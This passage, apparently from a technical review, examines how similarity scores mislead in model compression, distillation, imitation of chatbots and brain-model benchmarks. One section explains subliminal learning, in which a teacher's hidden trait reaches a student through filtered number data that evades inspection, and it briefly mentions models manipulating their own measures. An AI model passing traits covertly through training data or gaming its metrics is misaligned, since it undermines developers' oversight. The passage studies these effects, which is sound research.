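The same amount of probability moves in both rows, but it changes the chosen token only in the first, where the top two tokens had similar probabilities. KL is higher in the second row because it is sensitive to large proportional changes, and the probability of 0.05 more than doubled. KL also has no upper limit, so a few tokens with tiny probabilities can dominate it. For that reason, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prefer total variation in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. KL remains the usual choice. The popular program llama.cpp reports it along with top-1 agreement, and *Shifter Quantization* (2026) uses it as the main measure of quality.

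### What unchanged accuracy can hide

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Only one method, which kept 8 bits per weight, produced a negligible number of flips.

On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of making it right. Gains and losses still nearly cancel because models are less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. For the largest Llama 2 model, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong, and smaller gaps are easier to reverse. With one 4-bit method, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed,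 compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose the model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, then gets 30 of those wrong. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers also change, and if a third of those become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong, because the gains offset most of the losses.

Whether these flips matter depends on how people use the model. They may not matter to someone who needs only a benchmark score, but Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4. The flip rate also depends on the task, ranging from 2% to 4% on trivia questions and from 12% to 30% on multi-step arithmetic problems.

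Total variation can make the change look much larger than the flip rate does. Qamar and colleagues compressed Teuken, a seven-billion-parameter model, to 4 bits. On a test of physical common sense, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of its answers flipped, but total variation was 0.56, meaning that 56% of the probability moved between tokens. That figure covers every token the model could have produced right after the question, whereas accuracy depends only on how the model scores the candidate answers. Much of the probability may have moved between tokens that made no difference to the answer.

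### How divergence relates to changed tokens

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this relationship at the level of single tokens. The study used 802 altered copies of 19 open models, made with nine methods, including quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise. At every position in a text, the original and the copy received the same preceding words. Felicio counts a flip whenever the most likely next token changes, so this flip rate is 1 minus top-1 agreement.

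The fraction of chosen tokens that changed was a median of 1.05 times the total variation, and for 95% of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29 times. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of the chosen tokens changed, regardless of the model, text or compression method.

KL has no such fixed conversion rate. For one model on one text, flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, because a small alteration shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the alteration's size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Halving the number of flips therefore requires cutting KL to a quarter. Felicio found this pattern in models trained to tolerate rounding. Their KL was as low as 0.29 times that of ordinary quantization, but their flips were at best 0.55 times as many.

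The number of flips for a given KL also varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text. At the extremes, a KL of 0.01 would mean that 1.3% of tokens had changed in one case and 5.7% in another. Most of this variation comes from averaging. Compare two texts of ten tokens each:

| | KL at each token | Average KL | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.01 at all ten | 0.01 | 0.10 |
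| Text B | 0.20 at one, 0 at nine | 0.02 | 0.045 |

If the flip rate at each token is proportional to the square root of the KL there, text B has twice the KL but fewer than half the flips. Real texts also differ in this way. In worked solutions to arithmetic problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas in ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly. Total variation grows in direct proportion to the size of a small alteration, so averaging it over tokens does not cause this mismatch.

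This is why KL can put two compressed models in the wrong order. Felicio compared pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same original and ran on the same text, KL gave the better score to the copy with more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. When the models and texts could differ, it did so in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL is thus reliable for ranking copies within one report, but not for comparing figures from two reports that used different texts.

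The ratio is close to 1 because compression disturbs a model's outputs much as random noise would, not because a mathematical law fixes it there. Felicio proved an upper bound on flips for a given total variation, but real copies typically reached only 16% of it. On computer code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models in a preregistered test, but fell to 0.91 for one of three new models in a second preregistered test. Felicio didn't test distilled students, and there is less reason to expect the ratio to hold for them, because training changes a model in a particular direction. If both models can be run on the task, it is better to count the flips directly.

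### Changes for better or worse

A flip count gives the number of changes but not their effect on accuracy. In Felicio's clearest example, two pruned copies of a small Gemma model had the same KL on arithmetic problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy on those problems and the other gained 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split the flips into gains and losses. On a test of N questions,

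$$\text{copy's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{N}$$

whereas the number of flips is gains *plus* losses. They tested 28 quantized copies of one model, Qwen3.6, and 41 of another, Devstral. Across all the copies, a higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a non-significant −0.24 for Devstral. These are the copies that people are most likely to choose between. On coding problems that exactly one of two copies solved, picking the copy with the lower KL on that problem was right only 42% to 49% of the time.

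This collapse is partly built into the analysis, because Nikolić and colleagues defined the closest group by a KL threshold below which the correlation was not significant. The groups were also small, with 17 and 16 copies. KL still tracked the number of changed answers in these groups, with a correlation of 0.94 for Qwen, but the changes were about as likely to help as to hurt. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including one in the coding comparison.

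*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern by adding noise to six models. Accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly. Very small KL values are also hard to compute accurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard routine understated the average KL of two 8-bit copies by 19% and 4%. The routine returned negative values for up to 30% of tokens, although KL cannot be negative.

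### Students that fail to match their teachers

Unlike a compressed model, which starts as the original, a distilled student usually has to learn to match its teacher from scratch. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied how well students do this by training image classifiers only on their teachers' probabilities, not the correct labels.

In some experiments, student and teacher had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. A small student network that recognised handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. For a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added many synthetic images to the student's training data.

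The extra images raised agreement but brought the student's accuracy down towards the teacher's. With less data, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly.

Stanton and colleagues traced the poor match mainly to the training process. In a simpler version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When they started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, with at least 37.5% from the teacher, agreement rose to nearly 100%, so a matching student existed that ordinary training had not found.

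Even 80% agreement can overstate what a student learned from its teacher, because two accurate models agree on most items anyway. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way on a different teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. Its agreement was often nearly as high as that of the first teacher's own student. Much of the agreement therefore came from student and teacher both being right.

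Internal similarity was no better at predicting whether a student would give the same answers as its teacher. In one experiment, the CKA between the two was between 0.89 and 0.94 at three depths in the network, but they disagreed on 23% of the test images.

### When a closer match improves performance

Stanton and colleagues also used the averaged predictions of an ensemble of three networks as the teacher. The ensemble was more accurate than any student, and this time a closer match slightly improved the student's accuracy. This suggests that copying helps where the teacher is right and the student would otherwise be wrong.

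Later results mostly fit this rule. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) tested students that had less data than their teachers. On the photographs with 100 categories, a student with a tenth of the data reached 35% accuracy when trained on the correct labels and about 61% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. With all the data, distillation added only two points to 74%. Across different amounts of data, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. A student with little data has much to gain from a well-trained teacher, so most of what it copies is an improvement.

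*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found the same for models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider. Distillation brought the student closer to the teacher in all 30 pairs, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. But in the few cases where a student trained without a teacher would have done better than the teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors even when data are abundant.

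The link is weaker in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports on distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest gained about 10% on mathematical problems, but students that agreed more with their teachers did not generally perform better, and on two of the six mathematical tests they did significantly worse. One of those two tests had easy problems, and small students already agreed with a large teacher on up to 94.5% of them, so copying the teacher more closely could help little.

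Ramesh and colleagues also measured how closely students' reasoning matched their teachers', and again found almost no relationship with performance. Their main measure was BLEU, which counts words and phrases that two texts share. It gives a low score to a student that takes the same steps in different words, so the result reflects wording more than reasoning.

A student can also match its teacher's typical answer without matching the range of answers the teacher gives. Developers often train on one sampled response per question, so the student doesn't see what else the teacher might have written. Cui and Pei (2026) found in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that this makes each student's own answers less varied than they should be, while students from separate training runs still differ from one another. A fidelity score based on one answer per question would miss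 the lost variety, and one student's score may not apply to another. Cui and Pei recommend averaging several of the teacher's responses.

### Imitating a chatbot's style

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually withhold its probabilities, but anyone can collect its answers and train on them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

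The researchers then compared the style of the answers. To set an upper limit for similarity, they compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set it gave to the same prompts.

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
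| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the imitator scored close to the ceiling. But on a test of factual questions, broad imitation lowered the larger model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in the test raised the score to 27. So imitation could transfer ability, but mainly on the kind of task the training data covered.

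Crowd workers rated these models as close copies, and a fidelity score based on wording and format would have done the same. A useful score has to test facts, code and reasoning separately, on tasks that the imitation data did not cover. It should also include safety, since the imitation models became markedly less toxic by copying ChatGPT's refusals of some requests.

These results come from 2023 models and simple training on finished answers. A newer method, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own answers and uses the teacher to correct them. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested it with teachers that had learned extra facts, an extra skill in combining known facts, or both. The skill transferred but the facts did not, and a single fidelity score would average the two results.

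### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can resemble its teacher less than it appears to, but it can also resemble it in ways that nobody thought to check. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

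The effect can be strong. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter student showed the preference in 90.8% of its answers, close to the teacher's rate. The effect occurs most reliably when student and teacher come from the same original model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many topics. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn that a standard inspection of the training data would not catch the signal.

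Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights, and was strongest when that set was intermediate in size. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. One student model trained to favour wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. These experiments used open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose method is not public, so it isn't clear whether the same explanation applies there.

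A fidelity score computed on number sequences would measure only how well the student continues number sequences, not how it responds to questions about animals. To detect an inherited trait, researchers need to test the student on subjects absent from its training data, with the system prompts it will be used with. They also need to compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait, because two models with a common origin will share many preferences anyway.

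## Raising the score without matching the reference

The chatbot imitators of 2023 scored near the ceiling on measures of style while their answers to factual questions got worse. Scores that compare models with brains or people can rise in the same misleading way. Someone who knows how a benchmark computes its score can build an entry to exploit the method. Researchers who honestly try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score can also end up with a misleading score.

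Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people use it to make choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls the version without manipulation regressional Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse. It occurs whenever the measure and the target are imperfectly correlated. If a score is partly likeness and partly luck, the top scorer has probably been luckier than most. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term adversarial Goodhart for cases where a model actively manipulates the measure. New data will usually expose a lucky score, but may not expose an entry built around a flaw in the measure, because the flaw will still be there.

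### Turning noise into a near-perfect match

Cloos and colleagues optimised similarity scores directly to find out what a high score guarantees. They used recordings from five experiments on monkeys. For each one, they filled a table of the same size with random numbers. They then calculated how a small change to each number would affect the table's similarity to the recording, and used this to adjust all the numbers repeatedly until the score was close to its maximum of 1.

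Along the way, they checked whether a linear classifier could read details of the monkey's task from the table. In two of the experiments, a cue told the monkey to judge either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, and the classifier had to identify which. In the others, it had to identify the direction of a reach, the category of an object, or whether an image showed a texture or noise.

In one of the dot experiments, with recordings from an area called the frontal eye field, CKA came close to 1, but the classifier still did worse on the optimised numbers than on the real neurons. Plain linear regression had the same problem. The optimised numbers could therefore score almost perfectly while missing information that the monkey needed for its task.

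The cause is the same as in the earlier two-neuron example. The optimiser reproduced the dimension with the most variance first, and under CKA it reached the low-variance dimensions only when the score was already very high. The task information was spread over several dimensions, including some with low variance. Under angular Procrustes, the optimiser captured the low-variance dimensions much sooner.

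Ridge regression with cross-validation also failed at some penalty strengths. Cross-validation normally protects against overfitting, but here the optimiser was raising the cross-validated score itself, so it had indirect access to all the data.

Cloos and colleagues then looked for a threshold that would mark a good score. For each measure and dataset, they noted the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real neurons. For the other dot experiment, recorded in the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets for the same measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8, although the monkeys were doing much the same task.

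Much of this variation comes from how unevenly the variance is spread across dimensions. When the researchers replaced a recording with random numbers that matched its variance in each dimension, the optimiser captured the dimensions at nearly the same scores as before. To put a score in context, they suggest splitting the recorded neurons into two groups and comparing the groups with each other. If a model matches the neurons as well as other neurons from the same area do, its score is good for that dataset, whatever the number is.

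Unlike a model, an optimised table has no response to an image that wasn't in the experiment. A network has to compute its activity from the image, which rules out most such tables. The result also depends partly on the optimiser, since a different table with the same score might contain the task information. Some of the optimised tables were easier to classify than the real recordings, which the researchers couldn't fully explain. The experiment therefore shows that a table can score highly while lacking important information, but it doesn't show that any published model got its score this way.

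### Blurring the test images

Changing the input can also raise a score, without any change to the model. Until recently, the image generator Imagen had the highest error consistency with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, at 0.31. In 2023 Priyank Jaini and colleagues suggested that this might be because Imagen had learned to generate images rather than label them. That explanation would have been important for theories of human vision, because researchers have long debated whether the brain uses an internal generative model to recognise objects.

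Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, while the usual input is 224 by 224. They removed fine detail from the test images for OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate images, without changing the network.

| Input to OpenCLIP | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
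| Blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images was enough to put OpenCLIP ahead of Imagen, so Imagen's score is no longer evidence that generative training makes vision more human-like. Such training might still contribute, since Wolff and colleagues didn't test Imagen on full-size images. Blurring helped nearly all the other models they tried. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred images without retraining, while Jaini and colleagues had reached 0.78 by retraining a similar network on noisy images.

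Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring is justified because the participants' visual cortex never received the sharp pictures they looked at. The eye's optics blur the image, the retina has a limited number of receptors, and early processing loses more detail, especially when the image is visible for only 200 milliseconds. The contrast sensitivity function describes the combined effect by giving the faintest contrast people can detect at each level of detail. The blur that best approximates this function at 200 milliseconds is about as wide as the one that gave the highest error consistency.

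The researchers also filtered the images with the function itself, using measurements D. H. Kelly published in 1979, and got an error consistency of 0.365. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because nobody had fitted Kelly's measurements to the benchmark. Their explanation also fits a report by Wang and colleagues that networks that fail to control neurons' firing tend to design images with fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less.

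Some of the gain may be a side effect of lower accuracy, though. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average, and error consistency can be higher when two accuracies match. By the formula given earlier, the highest possible kappa against a person with 72% accuracy rises from 0.84 to 1. A proportional rise in OpenCLIP's score, from 0.28 to 0.33, would account for more than half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the benchmark averages over many conditions. A better test would compare blur with another kind of damage that lowers accuracy by the same amount. Wolff and colleagues tried removing coarse detail instead, which gave low error consistency, but accuracy fell too far for a fair comparison.

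So the gain is probably partly real, but it comes from giving the network input more like what people's brains receive. It isn't evidence that the network processes that input in a more human way.

The learned filter has the highest score, but that score is the least well supported. Wolff and colleagues fitted the filter's 12,544 parameters to the benchmark's images, which number fewer than 12,000, and held none out for testing. They forced the filter to be smooth and sparse to limit overfitting. That is good enough for checking that the best filter is roughly a blur, which was their purpose, but the extra 0.01 could easily come from fitting the filter to the test images.

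### The trade-off frontier and the shape-bias loophole

Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency to find out how much scores on the benchmark could still improve. For each set of images, they fixed the number of right answers and worked out which images a system should get right to agree best with the participants. These are mostly the images that many people got right. They repeated this for every possible number of right answers, combined the results across the benchmark, and discarded any combination that another one beat on both measures.

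The remaining combinations form a Pareto frontier, a curve on which a system can gain error consistency only by losing accuracy. The highest error consistency on the curve is the 0.674 mentioned earlier, so blurred OpenCLIP still has plenty of room to improve. It beats Imagen on both measures, but its accuracy is lower and its error consistency higher than on sharp images.

The frontier probably overstates what a real model could do. Wolff and colleagues built it from the participants' own answers, so a system could reach it by memorising those answers. A model given only the images may have a much lower limit.

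Shape bias ignores accuracy, so a model could name the shape in a dozen images, give irrelevant answers to all the others, and get a perfect score. The same thing can happen to a lesser degree by accident. As Wolff and colleagues increased the blur, shape bias kept rising even after error consistency had peaked and the models' errors were becoming less human-like.

### Choosing the best of many layers

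Researchers often report only the layer that best matches a brain area, which favours deep networks. Suppose 100 layers all have a true score of 0.30, but each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 100 will score about 0.35 on average, but only about 0.30 on new data. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their errors aren't independent and the real effect is smaller.

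Software makes it easy to try many options. BBScore, a toolkit from a Stanford course, offers 21 metrics and more than 60 models, and it can read out any layer. A researcher who tests a 12-layer network on a single set of recordings can choose which of 252 results to report, one for each metric at each layer.

Choosing layers separately for each brain area can also hide differences between how the model and the brain are organised. *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer* (Berrios and Deza, 2022) describes a network that had the highest V4 score on Brain-Score at the time. Berrios and Deza used the same layer to represent V1, V2 and V4, which are successive stages in the brain, so good scores for all three areas were not evidence that the network has the same stages.

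Flexible readouts add to the problem by making different networks look alike. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with brain scans of people viewing 62 objects. All nine predicted the scans well once the researchers had trained them on a task and fitted a weighted combination of their features to the data.

### The grid-cell case

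Selection can also mislead a whole field if researchers keep favouring models that do well on the same measure. The most detailed example concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. As an animal moves, each grid cell fires at points that form a regular triangular lattice. The cells belong to groups called modules, each with its own spacing, and each spacing is typically about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

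Several papers had reported that networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration, the tracking of one's position from one's own movements. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to test this. Most learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one unit resembling a grid cell.

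Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when each output unit had a peak of activity at one location with a dip around it, a pattern whose statistics favour a lattice. The width of the peak determined the lattice's spacing, and almost all of these networks had only one module. When the researchers made the outputs more varied, like those of real place cells (neurons that fire at particular locations), the networks still tracked their position but the grid-like units disappeared.

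But in 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues had found that networks with the special outputs predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. By the usual standard, this left hardly any room for improvement. Yet the networks had few grid cells and lacked the multiple modules found in the brain.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggest that the high scores may come from the number of dimensions in the networks' activity. A regression can fit more recordings if it has more independent patterns to combine. They measured this with the effective dimensionality:

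$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

where λ_r is the variance of dimension r. Ten dimensions with equal variance give 10, while two with variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. Networks with a higher effective dimensionality had higher published scores. The researchers warned that this was not yet strong evidence. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, later pointed out that two other groups had found a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

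In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to the whole field. They say that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, adopted neural predictivity as a proxy, and then overfitted to it. A companion paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, calls this an instance of Goodhart's law and argues that the field has mostly been rediscovering the general properties of linear regression.

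Feather and colleagues, who include Nayebi, reject this charge. They argue that scores should have kept climbing if researchers had been exploiting the measure, but scores have levelled off or fallen. The biggest gains came with real advances in AI, such as networks trained on ImageNet. They also dispute the role of dimensionality. One of the networks in the grid-cell study predicted the mouse recordings well despite its low dimensionality, and several studies of vision and hearing found that dimensionality didn't explain the scores.

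This answers the charge of gaming well, but it answers the problem of honest selection less well, because a measure can favour the wrong models even when the top score isn't changing. It also doesn't explain the missing modules. Part of the explanation may be that the entorhinal cortex contains many types of cell besides grid cells. Feather and colleagues note that models made up only of grid cells predict its activity poorly. A score averaged over all the cells can therefore be high even if the model gets the grid cells wrong. Such a score could summarise the region fairly but give little information about grid cells, its best-known feature.

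Later work supports the view that path integration alone is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks to integrate paths and keep the codes for different places well separated, and these networks developed several modules. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), concludes that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that also allows path integration. It is more positive about neural networks as models of the brain, and considers the grid-cell research a compelling case for combining them with clear experiments and thorough analysis.

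### The Brain-Score competitions

Brain-Score's 2022 competition rewarded the models with the highest average score across V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. The winning entry, "Bag of Tricks", scored 0.515. Berrios and Deza came second with 0.488, although they beat the winner on V4 and IT. They started with a standard vision transformer, rotated its training images and used adversarial training, which makes small changes to images to fool the network and then teaches it the correct label.

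| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.1% | 0.442 |
| With rotated images | 79.2% | 0.458 |
| With adversarial images | 64.6% | 0.462 |
| With both | 73.5% | 0.488 |

Each change raised the Brain-Score and lowered accuracy. Berrios and Deza had chosen the changes based on earlier findings about human vision, and they had some evidence from outside the benchmark that the changes made the network more human-like. When they altered an image to make the final network mistake it for another object, the image started to look like that object to people too, though this was the researchers' own impression rather than the result of a controlled experiment.

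Feather and colleagues cite the winning entry as evidence that simple changes to a model don't produce a perfect match. That seems fair, since even the winner scored only about half the maximum. But a competition selects the best of many entries, so some of the winner's lead may be luck.

Brain-Score (2024) reversed the aim and invited researchers to submit benchmarks that expose the flaws of leading models. It offered $10,000 in prizes for the neural and behavioural benchmarks on which models had the lowest average scores. The prizes give researchers a reason to look for failures that existing tests miss. The contest has a potential loophole, because every model would also score close to zero on recordings that were pure noise. A low score is informative only if the reference data are reliable enough for a good model to do better.

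### Defences

Held-out data are the main protection against lucky selection and memorisation. They work only if nobody has used them to choose or tune a model, and they work better if they differ in kind from the training data. In the Algonauts 2025 competition, teams trained models on 65 hours of brain recordings, mostly from people watching the television series *Friends*. The organisers then chose the winners by how well their models predicted responses to six films that were not in the training data (*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, 2025).

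Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded from the IT cortex of seven monkeys that saw 8,233 different images. They report in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* that the ranking of models changed drastically when the test images differed systematically from those used to fit the predictions.

Flexible readouts can make the wrong model score highest even on held-out data. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether researchers could identify the right model when it was among the candidates. They fitted 20 vision networks to human odd-one-out choices, then used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices that were about as variable as people's. Next they fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch. The network that had generated the choices should have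 predicted new ones best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices to learn from.

That is far better than the 5% expected by chance, but the errors were systematic: some networks tended to score highest on data that other networks had generated. Real comparisons are probably harder, since none of the candidates is exactly right. Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the fitted transformation, which changes how each network arranges the images. A fixed readout avoids this because it compares the network's activity unchanged. But it predicts people less well, and it can lead to rejecting a network that contains the right information but weights it differently.

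Control targets, such as Rahbar's shuffled brain responses, show how much of a score requires no real correspondence. They also helped in the grid-cell debate, where, according to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, other researchers found that the hexagonal patterns in an early, prominent network model were indistinguishable from those in smoothed random noise. But a control that destroys the whole correspondence can't reveal when a real correspondence is superficial, such as when a network predicts a shape-sensitive neuron's responses from texture.

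Using several measures makes it harder to benefit from any one measure's blind spot, if the measures differ enough. Cloos and colleagues tested this by optimising two scores at once on the frontal eye field recordings. A high CKA did not guarantee a high angular Procrustes score, but a Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a high CKA, so adding CKA to Procrustes would provide little extra protection. Scores from cross-validated ridge regression could be high or low at any Procrustes score, which makes those two measures a more useful pair.

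Even agreement between different measures would not have been enough to show that the grid-cell networks matched the brain circuit. Feather and colleagues note that fitted and unfitted measures led to similar conclusions about the entorhinal networks. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that the networks lacked modules by checking directly for them, because biologists already knew the circuit had them.

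## Whether a matching score shows the same computation

Biologists could see that the grid-cell networks lacked modules because they already knew that the real circuit has them. For most of the brain, researchers don't know what to look for, so they infer that two systems probably compute in the same way if they respond alike to many inputs. That may often be a good guess, but it doesn't follow logically, and networks with only two hidden units can show why.

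Suppose a neural network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). One network could compare the inputs. Its hidden units compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and its output is their sum. Another could count the 1s. Its hidden units compute a + b and max(0, a + b − 1), and its output is the first unit minus twice the second.

| Inputs | Hidden units, comparing network | Hidden units, counting network | Output of both |
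|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The two networks' outputs match on every input, but their hidden layers have little in common. A regression on the comparing network's units explains 9% of the variance in the counting network's units. RSA, with Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation, gives a score of −0.89, because the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce identical hidden activations in one network and the most distant ones in the other.

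Two networks can also have matching activity but perform different computations. If the comparing network's output used only its first hidden unit, the hidden layer would be unchanged and every representational measure would still give a perfect score. But the network would compute a different function and give the wrong output for the input 0, 1.

Changing a network's weights can also change its similarity score without changing its output. In a hidden layer of ten uncorrelated units with equal variance, multiplying one unit's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is only 0.34. Deep linear networks allow this kind of change for any invertible matrix A, because W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x. *Not all solutions are created equal*, the exact analysis of such networks mentioned in the opening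 section, proves that networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar representations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. Functional similarity here means that an ideal readout could do the task equally well from either representation. The theorem is therefore about what a system could compute from its activity. It does not contradict the example of the altered comparing network, which shows that what a system does compute is a separate matter.

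Their framework also explains why stitching, which joins the early part of one network to the later part of another, needs to work in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer converts one to the other. The output often can't replace the input, because the layer has discarded information.

### Picking out a known network

Logic alone can't establish how often real systems get matching scores while computing differently. Researchers can't check this with a brain, because they don't know how it computes. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with networks whose design they knew, and tested whether they could identify that design from the usual scores.

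Han and colleagues used six image networks. Three were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters all over an image. The other three were CORnet-S (which has recurrent connections), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer (which alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features). They treated each network in turn as the "brain" and tested how well all six designs matched it. The candidate with the same design as the "brain" had been trained on the same data from different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred neurons in a typical recording, and the units' responses had no noise.

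With regression, the right design usually scored highest, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, another design did. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent model CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist might have taken the same result from a brain as evidence of recurrence. With CKA, the right design always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when the researchers used all the units in a layer instead of 3,000.

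The images also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how well a score separates the right design from the wrong ones with an index:

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

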